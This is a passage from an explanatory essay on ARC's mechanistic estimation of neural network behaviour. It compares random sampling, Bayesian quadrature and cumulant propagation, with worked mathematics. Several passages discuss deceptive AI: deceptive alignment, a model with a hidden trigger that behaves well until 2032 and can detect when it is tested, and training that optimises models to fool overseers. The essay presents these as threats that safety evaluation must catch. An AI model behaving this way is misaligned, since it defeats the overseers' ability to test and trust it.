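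Sampling the remainder is often sensible in practice, and ARC doesn't object to it as a tool. ARC's contest for estimating the average output of random MLPs within a fixed computing budget allows any method. *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*, the announcement from the contest's host, AIcrowd, lists hybrid methods among the options. However, ARC's researchers expect the best possible algorithms for the problem to avoid black-box sampling entirely.

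The words "for any object" in Winer's rule extend it beyond the outputs of the network. Without them, one could avoid the rule by sampling g(x) = f(x) + 1 and subtracting 1 from the average. This gives exactly the sampling estimate of f, although no step generalises from sampled outputs of f itself. A control variate with h = 0 does the same thing, because the remainder is then the whole of f.

ARC applies this restriction to its own intermediate steps. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* deals with averages of long products, such as the probability that a random point satisfies many conditions at once. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and, after each step, replaces the running product with a simpler "sketch" to keep the calculation manageable. The sketch could be a list of the product's values at random points, but the researchers rule this out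 because it isn't mechanistic. They use linear algebra to find which components of the running product matter most for the final average, and keep those.

### Why parts count as well as the whole

Sampling the parts of a system can be far more efficient than sampling the whole. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Neyman imagines a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, and each has a probability of one in a million, then the probability that all three hold is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling the whole system would take about 10¹⁸ draws, but sampling each condition separately would take only about three million, a million for each condition.

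Neyman uses the example effectively to show the value of structural knowledge, but by Winer's rule only the multiplication is mechanistic. The three probabilities are still estimated from samples. If a condition holds for one in a million inputs, a million draws have a 37 per cent chance of missing it entirely. The chance of missing at least one of the three conditions is about 75 per cent, in which case the estimated product is 0. Several times as many draws would fix this, and Neyman notes that understanding the structure of each condition could do better still.

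Inferring the conditions' independence from samples as well would be much worse. Suppose a hidden trigger makes all three conditions true on one input in a billion. The trigger raises the probability of each condition by only a tenth of a per cent of its value, so even very accurate figures for the three parts would hardly reveal it. Three million draws would include no such input 99.7 per cent of the time. Yet the probability of catastrophe would be 10⁻⁹, a billion times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

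Winer makes a related argument about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because that serves some other aim. Winer calls analysing neurons one at a time an "extremely bad" way to establish that a model is safe, because a single neuron is too simple to be deceptive and any deception would lie in how the neurons interact. Breaking a model into simple pieces helps only if the pieces can't combine to produce a bad outcome. Winer suggests requiring the pieces to be independent, which a hundred samples cannot establish.

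People can misjudge even a single part of a model if they rely on the cases they have seen. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that individual neurons in BERT can seem to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex. It recommends distinguishing patterns that hold within one dataset from patterns that hold in general, a distinction that someone who had looked at only one dataset could not make.

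In 2025, ARC's researchers were still prepared to accept some facts about a network's computations without explaining them, such as a chess program's valuation of a queen at nine pawns. Christiano explains why this was worrying in a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical account by a former ARC researcher. If researchers may accept the queen's value without explanation, it is hard to say why they may not accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. Christiano now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For chess, that means calculating how much losing its queen lowers a program's chances of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than playing out the games would.

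## Why distrust random samples when statistics supports them?

A statistician could object to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) rule because random sampling doesn't require assuming that the unchecked inputs resemble the checked ones. Nearly all the possible samples have an average close to the true one, whatever the network computes. Neyman accepts this point in a post for ARC, and Wu and colleagues call sampling "the strong default" for the problem they study, so ARC needs a good reason to forbid the inference.

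### What a hundred draws guarantee

Wassily Hoeffding proved the standard guarantee in 1963. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then for m independent draws

P(|sample average − true average| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

For an interval that misses the truth at most a fraction α of the time, we set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for t:

t = √(ln(2/α) / 2m).

With 100 draws and α = 0.05, t is about 0.136. If the sample average is 0.2, the interval for the true average runs from about 0.06 to 0.34, and intervals computed this way miss the true average at most one time in twenty. With 10,000 draws, the interval narrows to ±0.014. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a more general form for samples in which some cases are more likely to be measured than others.

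Neyman's network, which returned 1 on all of a hundred inputs, shows how strongly statistics supports random samples. If its outputs lie between 0 and 1 and the inputs were random, its true average is above 0.86 with 95 per cent confidence. If the mechanistic estimate of 0.000095 were correct, the chance of a hundred ones in a row would be less than one in 10⁴⁰², so it would be absurd to bet on that estimate being close to the true average.

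The guarantee comes from counting samples. For any function with values between 0 and 1, at least 95 per cent of all possible samples of 100 inputs have an average within 0.136 of the function's true average. This is a mathematical fact, and the only assumption is that the sample we drew is one of the 95 per cent. Statisticians therefore don't need to assume, as Hilton says samplers do, that whatever made one output large is also at work elsewhere.

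In practice, people who sample usually calculate a narrower interval from the spread of the sample itself. Owen (2019), in *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo*, points out that the error in the interval's stated confidence level shrinks as 1/m, much faster than the error of the estimate. People who sample can therefore estimate their likely error more precisely than the average itself. Computers use pseudorandom numbers rather than truly random ones, but this rarely matters. Owen recalls a flaw in one generator that was serious enough to make the news, but the largest error reported by the researchers who found it was about 0.0005, in a quantity of about 1.5.

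### Where the guarantee stops

Hoeffding's bound needs a known range. If losses can be as high as B, a hundred draws give an interval of ±0.136·B. For the loss that is 100,000 on one input in 100,000, that is ±13,600. If we know the variance instead, Chebyshev's inequality gives ±141. Both intervals are valid, but they are too wide to be much use when the true average is 1.01.

Owen defends Monte Carlo but names two situations in which the usual confidence intervals become unreliable: when values are very skewed, as with rare events, and when their variance is infinite. In those cases, Owen writes, we might have to turn to the scientific understanding behind the construction of the function. This is close to what ARC's programme tries to do.

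The draws must also come from the distribution we care about. Suppose a hundred draws all have a loss of 0. Then the true average loss is at most 0.136 with 95 per cent confidence. If a new distribution makes some inputs up to r times as likely as before, the average loss can grow by a factor of up to r. At r = 8 the bound is above 1, the maximum possible loss, so it gives us no information. Real changes in distribution can be much larger than that.

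Finally, Hoeffding's interval is only reliable if we choose the function before drawing the samples. Suppose a million programs answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, so each has a true error rate of 0.5. If they all answer the same 100 questions, the best of them will typically get only about 26 wrong. Hoeffding's interval for that program would end at 0.40, below its true error rate, because we used the same questions to choose the program and to judge it.

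One remedy is to widen the interval until it covers every candidate, which for a million programs means ±0.30. For a neural network with 327,680 weights stored at 16 bits each, covering every possible setting and getting back to ±0.136 takes nearly 100 million draws. Drawing a hundred new questions is much easier. The original guarantee then applies again, even if an adversary built the program, as long as the adversary could not foresee or influence the new draws. Optimising a network to look good therefore doesn't by itself make a fresh sample misleading about the average.

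### ARC's argument, premise by premise

ARC's researchers have not formally argued for distrusting random samples, but their posts and talks suggest an argument. A sample shows that there is some reason for an average, but not what the reason is. People who don't know the reason can't tell where the pattern stops, so their inference may fail when the inputs change or when some process has selected the system for looking good.

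A sample doesn't identify the reason for an average, but there may not be one. In Neyman's circuit that depends on only ten bits, the 49 per cent is an accident, and sampling measures accidental averages as well as any others. In another post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer describes the No-Coincidence Principle, ARC's name for the idea that every behaviour that defies a heuristic prediction has a structural reason. Sampling works without this principle, though ARC needs it. Someone who wants only the average also doesn't need to know the reason for it.

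The premise about where patterns stop is stronger. Hilton imagines a model that checks, on every input, whether the year is 2032 yet. It behaves perfectly until then and does something completely different afterwards. A random sample of today's inputs correctly shows that the model behaves well on today's inputs. But a model without the date check would give the same outputs, so we can't tell from the sample which of the two we have, though we could if we found the date check in the weights.

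A tester could try to sample inputs from 2032 by changing the dates on news articles, but Hilton thinks an intelligent model would notice inconsistencies and work out that it was being tested. Hilton suggests randomising details nobody can predict, such as the president's name, in the hope that a small share of the articles will convince the model. Random sampling would rarely produce a convincing article, but an estimator based on the model's weights might still show that the dangerous branch can be reached.

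A mechanistic estimate is also specific to a particular distribution, and no longer applies when the distribution changes. A listener asked Hilton why the probability of a catastrophe on an ordinary distribution should represent its probability on a more adversarial one. Hilton answered that all adversarial training has this problem, but wasn't sure this was a very good answer. The explanation of the network may still hold on the new distribution, because the date check is still in the weights, but this helps only if the explanation includes that check.

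On selection, Winer argues that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us. Fresh samples solve this problem when we estimate the average over the sampled distribution, but the objection is a good one for any other conclusion. If training would make a trustworthy model and a date-checking model equally certain to pass a test, passing it doesn't change the odds between them. Someone who thought one model in a hundred had a date check should still think so after a million passes.

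Sample averages are reliable estimates of ordinary averages when losses are bounded and the samples are fresh draws from the right distribution. The argument shows only that good behaviour in a sample is weak evidence about changed inputs, very rare events and models that can recognise a test. The rule goes further by forbidding all extrapolation, even where sampling works well. Neyman's main defence of the rule is a research prediction that estimators obeying it should do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

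### Hume's problem and Goodman's emeralds

In 1739 David Hume argued that nobody can justify inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic doesn't guarantee the inference, because the sun could fail to rise tomorrow without contradiction. We also can't justify it by pointing out that such inferences have worked so far, because expecting them to keep working is another inference of the same kind. Winer's wording of the rule is close to Hume's doubt restated as an instruction.

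But Hume's argument does little to support the rule. Hume was concerned with the future, which nobody can sample at random. A researcher with a defined input distribution can sample from all of it, and can then rely on the counting argument instead of assuming that nature is uniform. The philosopher Donald Williams argued in *The Ground of Induction* (1947) that this kind of counting answers Hume in general, which is much more contentious. Hume's doubt also gives no reason to prefer 100/2ⁿ to 1 as an estimate. A thorough sceptic would give no estimate, whereas a mechanistic estimator assigns an unproved default to every unchecked case.

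A network differs from the sunrise in that its unchecked outputs already follow from its weights. ARC therefore loses less by giving up induction, because it can use the weights to deduce those outputs instead.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) is closer to ARC's worry. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future time and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds not examined before that time.

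Hilton's model is a version of Goodman's puzzle, with "well behaved" in place of "green" and "well behaved until 2032" in place of "grue". Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used successfully in predictions, such as "green". That would lead us to trust the model despite its date check. Examining the model's weights could settle the question, whereas Goodman's observers had only the emeralds. The puzzle still doesn't count against random sampling from the whole population, because emeralds examined before a deadline are not a random sample of all emeralds.

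### O'Hagan's objections and Bayesian quadrature

Statisticians have had a similar dispute since 1987, when Anthony O'Hagan published "Monte Carlo is Fundamentally Unsound". Rasmussen and Ghahramani restate its two objections in *Bayesian Monte Carlo*.

One objection to random sampling is that the estimate can depend on how someone chose the points, as well as on the function's values there. In importance sampling, the sampler draws some inputs more often than they occur and gives them less weight to compensate. Two people could run the same inputs, get the same outputs and still report different averages because they had drawn the inputs from different distributions. O'Hagan considered the choice of distribution irrelevant, since both people had learned the same things about the function.

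The other objection is that a plain average ignores where the points lie. Suppose three draws give outputs of 0, 1 and 1, but the third input is the same as the second. The sample average is 0.67, although the third run added no information and the outputs for the two distinct inputs average 0.5. The mechanistic formula avoids this by counting each checked input once.

O'Hagan's alternative, now known as Bayesian quadrature, treats the function as the uncertain quantity and the points as given. It begins with a prior, which assigns a covariance to the outputs at every pair of inputs. This is usually high for inputs that are close together. With a prior mean of 0, the estimate after m checks is

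estimate = zᵀK⁻¹f.

Here f lists the observed outputs, K holds the covariances between the checked inputs, and z gives each checked input's average covariance with all inputs. K⁻¹ keeps near-duplicate inputs from counting twice.

This formula can express both sides of the disagreement over Neyman's hundred inputs. Suppose that, under the prior, every output has a variance of 1 and different outputs are uncorrelated. With N equally likely inputs, K is the identity matrix and every entry of z is 1/N, so a hundred outputs of 1 give an estimate of 100/N, which is the mechanistic estimate. If every pair of outputs instead has a correlation of 0.5, the same hundred outputs give an estimate of 0.99. The two sides disagree about whether one may assume that correlation without identifying its source.

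In a one-dimensional example, Rasmussen and Ghahramani found that after about ten points, the error of Bayesian quadrature fell much faster than that of simple Monte Carlo. Bayesian quadrature also beat the best possible importance sampler, which can't be built without already knowing the answer. With very few points, its estimates were sometimes far off and given with too little uncertainty, because the points happened to make the function look smoother than it was. Rasmussen and Ghahramani also warn that functions of many variables can be hard to model. On another problem, the method occasionally gave negative estimates for a quantity that can't be negative.

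Owen doubts that the error bars of Bayesian quadrature mean much. People mostly choose the prior because it is familiar and easy to compute with, so the resulting probability "is not anybody's belief". The computing time also usually grows as n³ for n points. In one of Owen's comparisons, a method that spreads points evenly and takes a plain average could use about 2,000 points in the time Bayesian quadrature needs for 127, and is then much more accurate. These objections to priors chosen for convenience don't apply to covariances calculated from a network's weights, but that calculation must also be fast enough to compete.

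### Yudkowsky on blind search

In November 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general case against randomness in *Worse Than Random*, arguing that adding it to an algorithm can help only if some step was doing worse than random. His example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A program that keeps entering the same wrong combination will never open it, so choosing at random is a great improvement and takes 160,000 attempts on average. But trying combinations without repeating any takes only about 80,000 on average. MinibearRex summarises the argument in *seq rerun worse than random*, saying that anyone who recognises that a system is doing worse than random ought to be able to design a better one that isn't random.

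Yudkowsky took this further in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. He recommends suspicion whenever a paper credits an improvement to randomness, because either the original algorithm was doing something stupid or the random one has a hidden disadvantage. ARC's researchers have a similar intuition. Hilton calls random sampling a kind of blind search, and Wu and colleagues hold that checking things blindly should never be better than deliberately choosing which things to check.

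A commenter on MinibearRex's post objected that for some problems, a known randomised algorithm provably beats every deterministic one. This can happen when an opponent knows the algorithm. Suppose half of a network's 2²⁰ inputs return 1, and we want to find one by running the network on different inputs. A random search needs two attempts on average. If we check in a fixed order, an opponent who knows the order can make the first 524,288 inputs return 0.

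The objection matters here because ARC worries about models that training has selected to look good. Random checks made after training defend against this, since training could not have tailored the model to them. ARC's reply has to be that a mechanistic estimator also reads the weights after training, so it isn't limited to running inputs in a fixed order. Yudkowsky's argument supports using whatever one knows about a function, but it doesn't show that one always knows enough to do better than random sampling.

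### The Robins–Ritov example

In 1997, James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known counterexample to O'Hagan's view. *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models* (Robins, Hernán and Wasserman, 2014) illustrates it with a health insurer that wants to know what fraction of its patients will have a heart attack next year. An epidemiologist has followed 5,000 patients and recorded 300 risk factors for each. Because heart attacks are rare, the epidemiologist deliberately oversampled patients who seemed to be at high risk.

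Suppose half of 10,000 patients have a 20 per cent risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 2 per cent risk, so the true average is 11 per cent. The epidemiologist follows 90 per cent of the high-risk patients and 10 per cent of the low-risk ones. She records 900 heart attacks among 4,500 high-risk patients and 10 among 500 low-risk patients. The sample average is therefore 910/5,000, or 18.2 per cent, which is much too high.

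The Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each result by the probability of measuring it:

estimate = (1/n) · [sum of Y/π(X) over the measured cases].

Here n is the total number of patients, measured or not; Y is 1 for a patient who had a heart attack and 0 otherwise; and π(X) is the chance of measuring a patient with risk factors X. In the example, the formula gives (900/0.9 + 10/0.1)/10,000 = 11 per cent. Each heart attack observed in the low-risk group counts as ten, because the epidemiologist followed only one low-risk patient in ten.

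With only two groups, a Bayesian could estimate the risk in each and combine the estimates. But 300 yes-or-no risk factors allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ profiles, so almost every patient has a unique one, and nearly all profiles are never observed. If the prior treats the risks of different profiles as unrelated, data from 5,000 patients leave the Bayesian's estimate practically unchanged.

Knowing the sampling probabilities doesn't help this Bayesian unless the prior links them to the risks, because otherwise they enter the calculation as known constants and cancel out. Robins and colleagues argue that the prior often shouldn't link them. If the Bayesian is the world's leading heart expert, learning which patients a less expert colleague thought were at high risk will not change the Bayesian's view of anyone's risk.

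Robins and Ritov proved that an estimator that doesn't use the sampling probabilities cannot be uniformly consistent. This means that no sample size, however large, guarantees an estimate close to the truth for every possible pattern of risks and sampling probabilities. The weighted average does come with such a guarantee. If every case has at least a probability δ of being measured, Robins and Wasserman give the 95 per cent interval as

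±√(ln 40 / (2nδ²)).

When δ = 1, this is Hoeffding's interval. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.1, the interval is ±0.43, so the guarantee can be too weak to be useful. Robins and Wasserman add that the simple weighted average can exceed 1 and is often inefficient. They recommend improved versions.

Robins and Wasserman wrote their post in reply to the economist Christopher Sims, who had suggested several ways for a Bayesian to succeed, such as modelling the weighted results, Y/π(X), instead of the original data. They agree that this works, and that a prior carefully designed to depend on π works too. But they call both "frequentist pursuit", because the Bayesian adopts them only to reproduce the weighted average. Assuming that similar patients have similar risks doesn't help much with so many variables, since the assumption would have to be extremely strong. The result in *On that example of Robins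 and Ritov* (2022) also makes an exception for priors that depend on the sampling probabilities, so it doesn't rule out every Bayesian method.

### How closely the example matches Neyman's hundred inputs

Neyman's estimator resembles the Bayesian who fails. Both start with a default for every case, treat different cases as unrelated, and keep the default for any case nobody has observed. Neyman's estimator would also return 100/2ⁿ whether someone had drawn the hundred inputs at random or picked them to mislead. O'Hagan would approve of ignoring this difference, but the Robins–Ritov example shows that ignoring it can lead to a wrong estimate. If the inputs were random, their randomness is why a hundred outputs of 1 are such strong evidence.

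The theorem doesn't apply to the hundred inputs, because the failure it describes requires sampling probabilities that vary in a complicated way, and Neyman's inputs would all be equally likely. Robins and Wasserman mention a 1969 result by William Ericson for when every unit has a probability of 1/2 of being measured. There, a Bayesian with a suitable prior learns the average about as fast as the weighted estimator, without using the sampling probabilities. Under such a prior, all cases are interchangeable, so each result is evidence about the rest, much like the correlation of 0.5 in the quadrature example. In Neyman's case, the presumption that different outputs are unrelated is enough to keep the estimate low.

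The epidemiologist can learn about patients' risks only by following patients, and the theorem covers estimators that have only such data. A mechanistic estimator also has the network's weights, which determine every output. O'Hagan and Yudkowsky are right that a plain average wastes this kind of information. But an estimator that can't extract anything useful from the weights is no better off than the failing Bayesian, and on Neyman's network it would be much less accurate than the average of a hundred random draws.

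## Estimating behaviour from the weights

ARC's estimators pass a summary of the input distribution through the network one step at a time. Each step calculates a new summary from the old one and the weights. We know the input distribution, so the starting summary is correct. Errors occur when the true next summary would take too long to calculate and the estimator makes a default assumption instead, usually that two quantities are unrelated.

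### A circuit with a shared input

Take a circuit with three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability:

C = (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

An AND gate returns 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so it multiplies them. Mean propagation keeps only each gate's average output, and multiplies averages wherever the circuit multiplies values. Each input has an average of 1/2, so it estimates an average of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 for each inner gate and 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the whole circuit. The true average is 1/8, because the circuit returns 1 only when all three inputs are 1.

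The mistake is in the last multiplication. Both inner gates use x₂, so when one of them returns 1, the other is more likely to do so too. For any two quantities A and B,

E[AB] = E[A]·E[B] + Cov(A, B),

and mean propagation leaves out the covariance. Covariance propagation, which Christiano and colleagues describe alongside it, also keeps the covariance of every pair. For a product XY and a third quantity Z it uses the rule

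Cov(XY, Z) = E[X]·Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]·Cov(X, Z).

The variance of x₂ is 1/4, so the covariance of x₁x₂ with x₂ is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Applying the rule again, the covariance of x₁x₂ with x₂x₃ is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is correct. (The rule omits a term for three-way relationships, but that term is 0 in both steps here.)

Both answers are mechanistic because neither calculation involves running the circuit or treats unchecked inputs as similar to checked ones. But "mechanistic" describes how an estimate is derived, not how accurate it is. The estimate of 1/16 is only half the true value, and an average of 28 random runs would typically be as accurate.

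Christiano and colleagues give a similar example, in which the last gate returns 1 if exactly one of two earlier gates does. Those gates also share an input, and treating them as independent gives 30/64, or about 0.47, while the true value is 0.25. The error is more drastic in their example from number theory. If we presume that "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" are unrelated, we would expect infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, by contrast, all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent.

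### A network with two hidden neurons

The same thing happens in a neural network. Let the input x be a standard Gaussian, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), output = ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

Each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If we assume they are independent, their difference has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If we also treat the difference as Gaussian, the average output is the standard deviation divided by √(2π), or 0.329.

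However, one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The variance of a difference is the sum of the variances minus twice the covariance, so the variance of h₁ − h₂ is 0.682 + 0.318 = 1. The average output is then 1/√(2π) = 0.399. This is the true value, because h₁ − h₂ equals x.

The estimate of 0.329 used two heuristic assumptions. One was false, but the other, that the difference h₁ − h₂ is Gaussian, was true. If we change the minus sign to a plus, the output becomes ReLU(h₁ + h₂) = |x|, which averages 0.798. We can correctly calculate the mean of h₁ + h₂, 0.798, and its variance, 0.363. But a Gaussian with that mean and variance is negative about 9 per cent of the time, whereas |x| is never negative. ReLU turns those negative values into zeros, which raises the estimate to 0.824. To correct it, we need to know something about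 the shape of the distribution as well as the covariance.

### Cumulants

Cumulants are a series of summary statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. The third-order cumulant of three quantities, κ(X, Y, Z), is whatever remains of their average product after accounting for the means and the covariances:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z) + E[Z]Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

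Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, scored +1 and −1, and Z is their product. All three averages are 0, and so are all three covariances, because any two of the variables are independent. But XYZ is always 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. Nobody could find this relationship by examining the variables in pairs. In general, the average product of k quantities is a sum over all the ways of dividing them into groups, where each term is the product of the cumulants of its groups.

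Several properties make cumulants convenient for this purpose. The joint cumulant of a set of quantities is 0 if some of them are independent of all the others. For Gaussian quantities, all cumulants from the third order up are 0, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The cumulants of a matrix multiplication's output, at every order, can be computed exactly from those of its input.

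A single quantity also has cumulants. The third measures how lopsided its distribution is, and for |x| it is 0.218. Including it lowers the estimate from 0.824 to 0.802, close to the true value of 0.798. If we then add the correction for the fourth cumulant alone, the estimate rises to 0.805, which is slightly less accurate. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen sometimes even with an ideal estimator, because one valid consideration can move an estimate away from the truth when others are missing.

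Cumulant propagation carries cumulants up to a chosen order from one step to the next and treats any it does not track as 0. This extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups. The estimator treats n quantities as having no interaction beyond what smaller groups explain, unless someone has pointed one out.

This default can produce impossible answers. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, X, Y and Z each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but the covariance of X and Z is untracked. Setting it to 0 gives an average of −1.2 for (X − 2Y + Z)², though a square can't be negative. A more sensible default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, since X and Z are both closely tied to Y, and this gives 0.42. Tracking every covariance also solves the problem, but the same problem can arise with higher-order cumulants. In 2022, Christiano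 and colleagues knew of no general fix that didn't take exponentially more computing time.

### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

Cumulants are easy to calculate for sums and products, but ReLU has a kink and is neither. Wu and colleagues therefore approximate it with a polynomial. They choose the one that fits best on average over a Gaussian, so the fit is closest where the neuron's input usually lies. For a standard Gaussian input, the approximation starts

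ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5·z + 0.199·(z² − 1).

The approximation gives 2.00 at z = 2 and 0.00 at z = −2, both almost exactly right. It is least accurate near the kink at z = 0, where it gives 0.20 instead of 0, and far out in the tails. Still, these few terms account for about 97 per cent of the variance of ReLU(z). The polynomials 1, z, z² − 1 and so on are the Hermite polynomials. Each neuron has its own approximation, fitted to the estimated mean and variance of its input.

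This leads to a series for the covariance of two activations. If the inputs to two ReLU neurons are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, then

Cov(ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)) = 0.25·ρ + 0.0796·ρ² + 0.0066·ρ⁴ + …

In the network with two hidden neurons, z₁ is x and z₂ is −x, so ρ = −1. The table shows how stopping the series early affects the estimate of ReLU(h₁ − h₂).

| Terms kept | Covariance of h₁ and h₂ | Estimated average output |
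|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.329 |
| One | −0.250 | 0.434 |
| Two | −0.170 | 0.403 |
| Three | −0.164 | 0.401 |
| All | −0.159 | 0.399 |

With one term the estimate overshoots, but its error is only half of what it was with none.

In a wide network with random weights, the first term of the series is usually enough. The correlation between two different neurons' inputs is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons per layer, so the later terms matter less as the network gets wider. For n = 256, the correlation is about 1/16 and the second term is 2 per cent of the first.

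The variance of a single neuron is different because it is the neuron's covariance with itself, so ρ = 1 at any width. The first term alone gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, so an estimator that dropped the later terms would miss 27 per cent of every neuron's variance. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate each variance separately, as the average of ReLU(z)² minus the square of the average of ReLU(z), both of which have formulas. They apply the same idea to higher-order cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a smaller related one, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

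### One layer of covariance propagation

Put together, covariance propagation starts with the input's means (all 0) and covariance matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere), and then repeats these steps for each layer:

1. Multiply the means by the weights, μ → Wμ, and the covariances on both sides, Σ → WΣWᵀ. This is exact if the figures for the previous layer are.
2. Treat each neuron's input as Gaussian with the mean μ and standard deviation σ just calculated. The average activation is μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. A similar formula gives the variance.
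3. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance of their inputs by Φ(μ/σ) for one neuron and Φ(μ/σ) for the other. This is the first term of the series, and Φ(μ/σ) is the probability that a neuron's input is positive.

The means after the last matrix multiplication are the estimate. The method never runs an input through the network. In a post for the Alignment Research Center, Neyman counts it as mechanistic because its answer is deduced from the network's structure.

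Covariance propagation is older than ARC's experiments with it. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general series for Gaussian inputs. In its tests with noisy images of handwritten digits, the calculated output means and variances were consistently close to those from 75,000 random draws. Wu and colleagues extend the calculation to cumulants of any order.

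The procedure above is the case K = 2, where K is the highest order of cumulant the algorithm tracks. K = 1 is a form of mean propagation that keeps one extra number per layer, the average variance of its neurons. For larger K, the algorithm tracks every cumulant up to order K. It drops higher-order cumulants (apart from one overall sum of order K + 1 when K is odd) and the parts of the ReLU formula that shrink fastest as the network gets wider.

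Gabriel Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) named this general pattern. A deduction step works out the consequences of the current summary, and a projection step simplifies the result before it grows too large to handle. In cumulant propagation the two steps partly merge, because the algorithm never calculates most of the terms it would drop.

### Wide random networks

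Wu and colleagues tested these algorithms on ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and up to 256 neurons per layer. They drew every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs through each network, far more than the compute limits of the tested methods allowed.

The theory predicts that the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ, and the measured errors followed this closely in wide networks. To reach the same error, sampling needs about nᴷ runs of roughly n² operations each, or nᴷ⁺² in total. The basic version of cumulant propagation needs about nᴷ⁺¹ operations. When K is 3 or more, a "factorized" version gives the same answer in about nᴷ operations by storing the largest table of cumulants in compressed form.

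Since K has to be a whole number, a target that lies between two powers of n requires the next higher K, which reduces the saving. The paper proves that reaching a mean squared error of order ε² takes time of order n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. At width 256, this would be a 256-fold saving, but the theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't guarantee a saving of that size at any particular width. It also assumes a fixed number of layers, a target for ε² no larger than about 1/n², and activation functions that are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, and although Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended to it, the evidence for ReLU is experimental for now.

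That evidence is strong for shallow networks. With four hidden layers and a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, and sometimes reached the same error with less than 1/100 of the operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a factor of 1,000. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws. It improved on simple Monte Carlo by a factor of 1 to 10, so the choice of plain sampling as the baseline does not explain the new algorithms' advantage. The results were similar for ReLU, GELU and tanh activation functions.

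Because the estimate is a smooth function of the weights, one can also train a network by gradient descent on the estimate instead of on a sampled loss. In a small demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 this way to imitate a random network of width 16. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent with similar computation per step. One possible reason is that the calculated loss has a systematic error, which can push every training step in the same direction, while the errors from random batches tend to cancel out over many steps.

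### Limits of the method

The main limitation is that all of this relies on random weights. Random weights mix many activations into each sum, so the sums are close to Gaussian and the higher cumulants are small. Training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and an algorithm that drops them by default will then be wrong. In its summary of the paper, the Alignment Research Center compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The step to trained networks would require explaining what training has added, and the Center expects it to be much harder.

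The estimates also become less accurate with depth, because each layer adds approximation errors to those from earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 4 for K = 2 and by 16 for K = 4. Sampling error does not grow with depth, and at width 256 with eight hidden layers, the algorithms already do worse than sampling when K = 4. A wider network would restore their advantage, but in narrow, deep networks a higher K can make the estimate less accurate. Wu and colleagues believe that some other mechanistic algorithm could avoid this loss of accuracy with depth, but they have not found one. For the 32-layer networks in ARC's contest, *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) adds a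 learned correction to propagated cumulants.

The figure of 1/100 also refers to arithmetic operations, not running time. In running time, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they are often slower on deeper ones. Most of the time goes to a small share of the operations, which the researchers wrote in ordinary Python and did little to optimize. Their operation count also assumes software that exploits symmetry, for example by calculating the covariance of A and B only once, which their own code does not yet do. They expect better software to close most of the gap, which is plausible because most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, but until someone writes that software, the advantage for most of these networks is theoretical.

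### Products of random factors

ARC has applied the same approach to problems outside neural networks. The averages of long products in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, from ARC, include three well-known problems:

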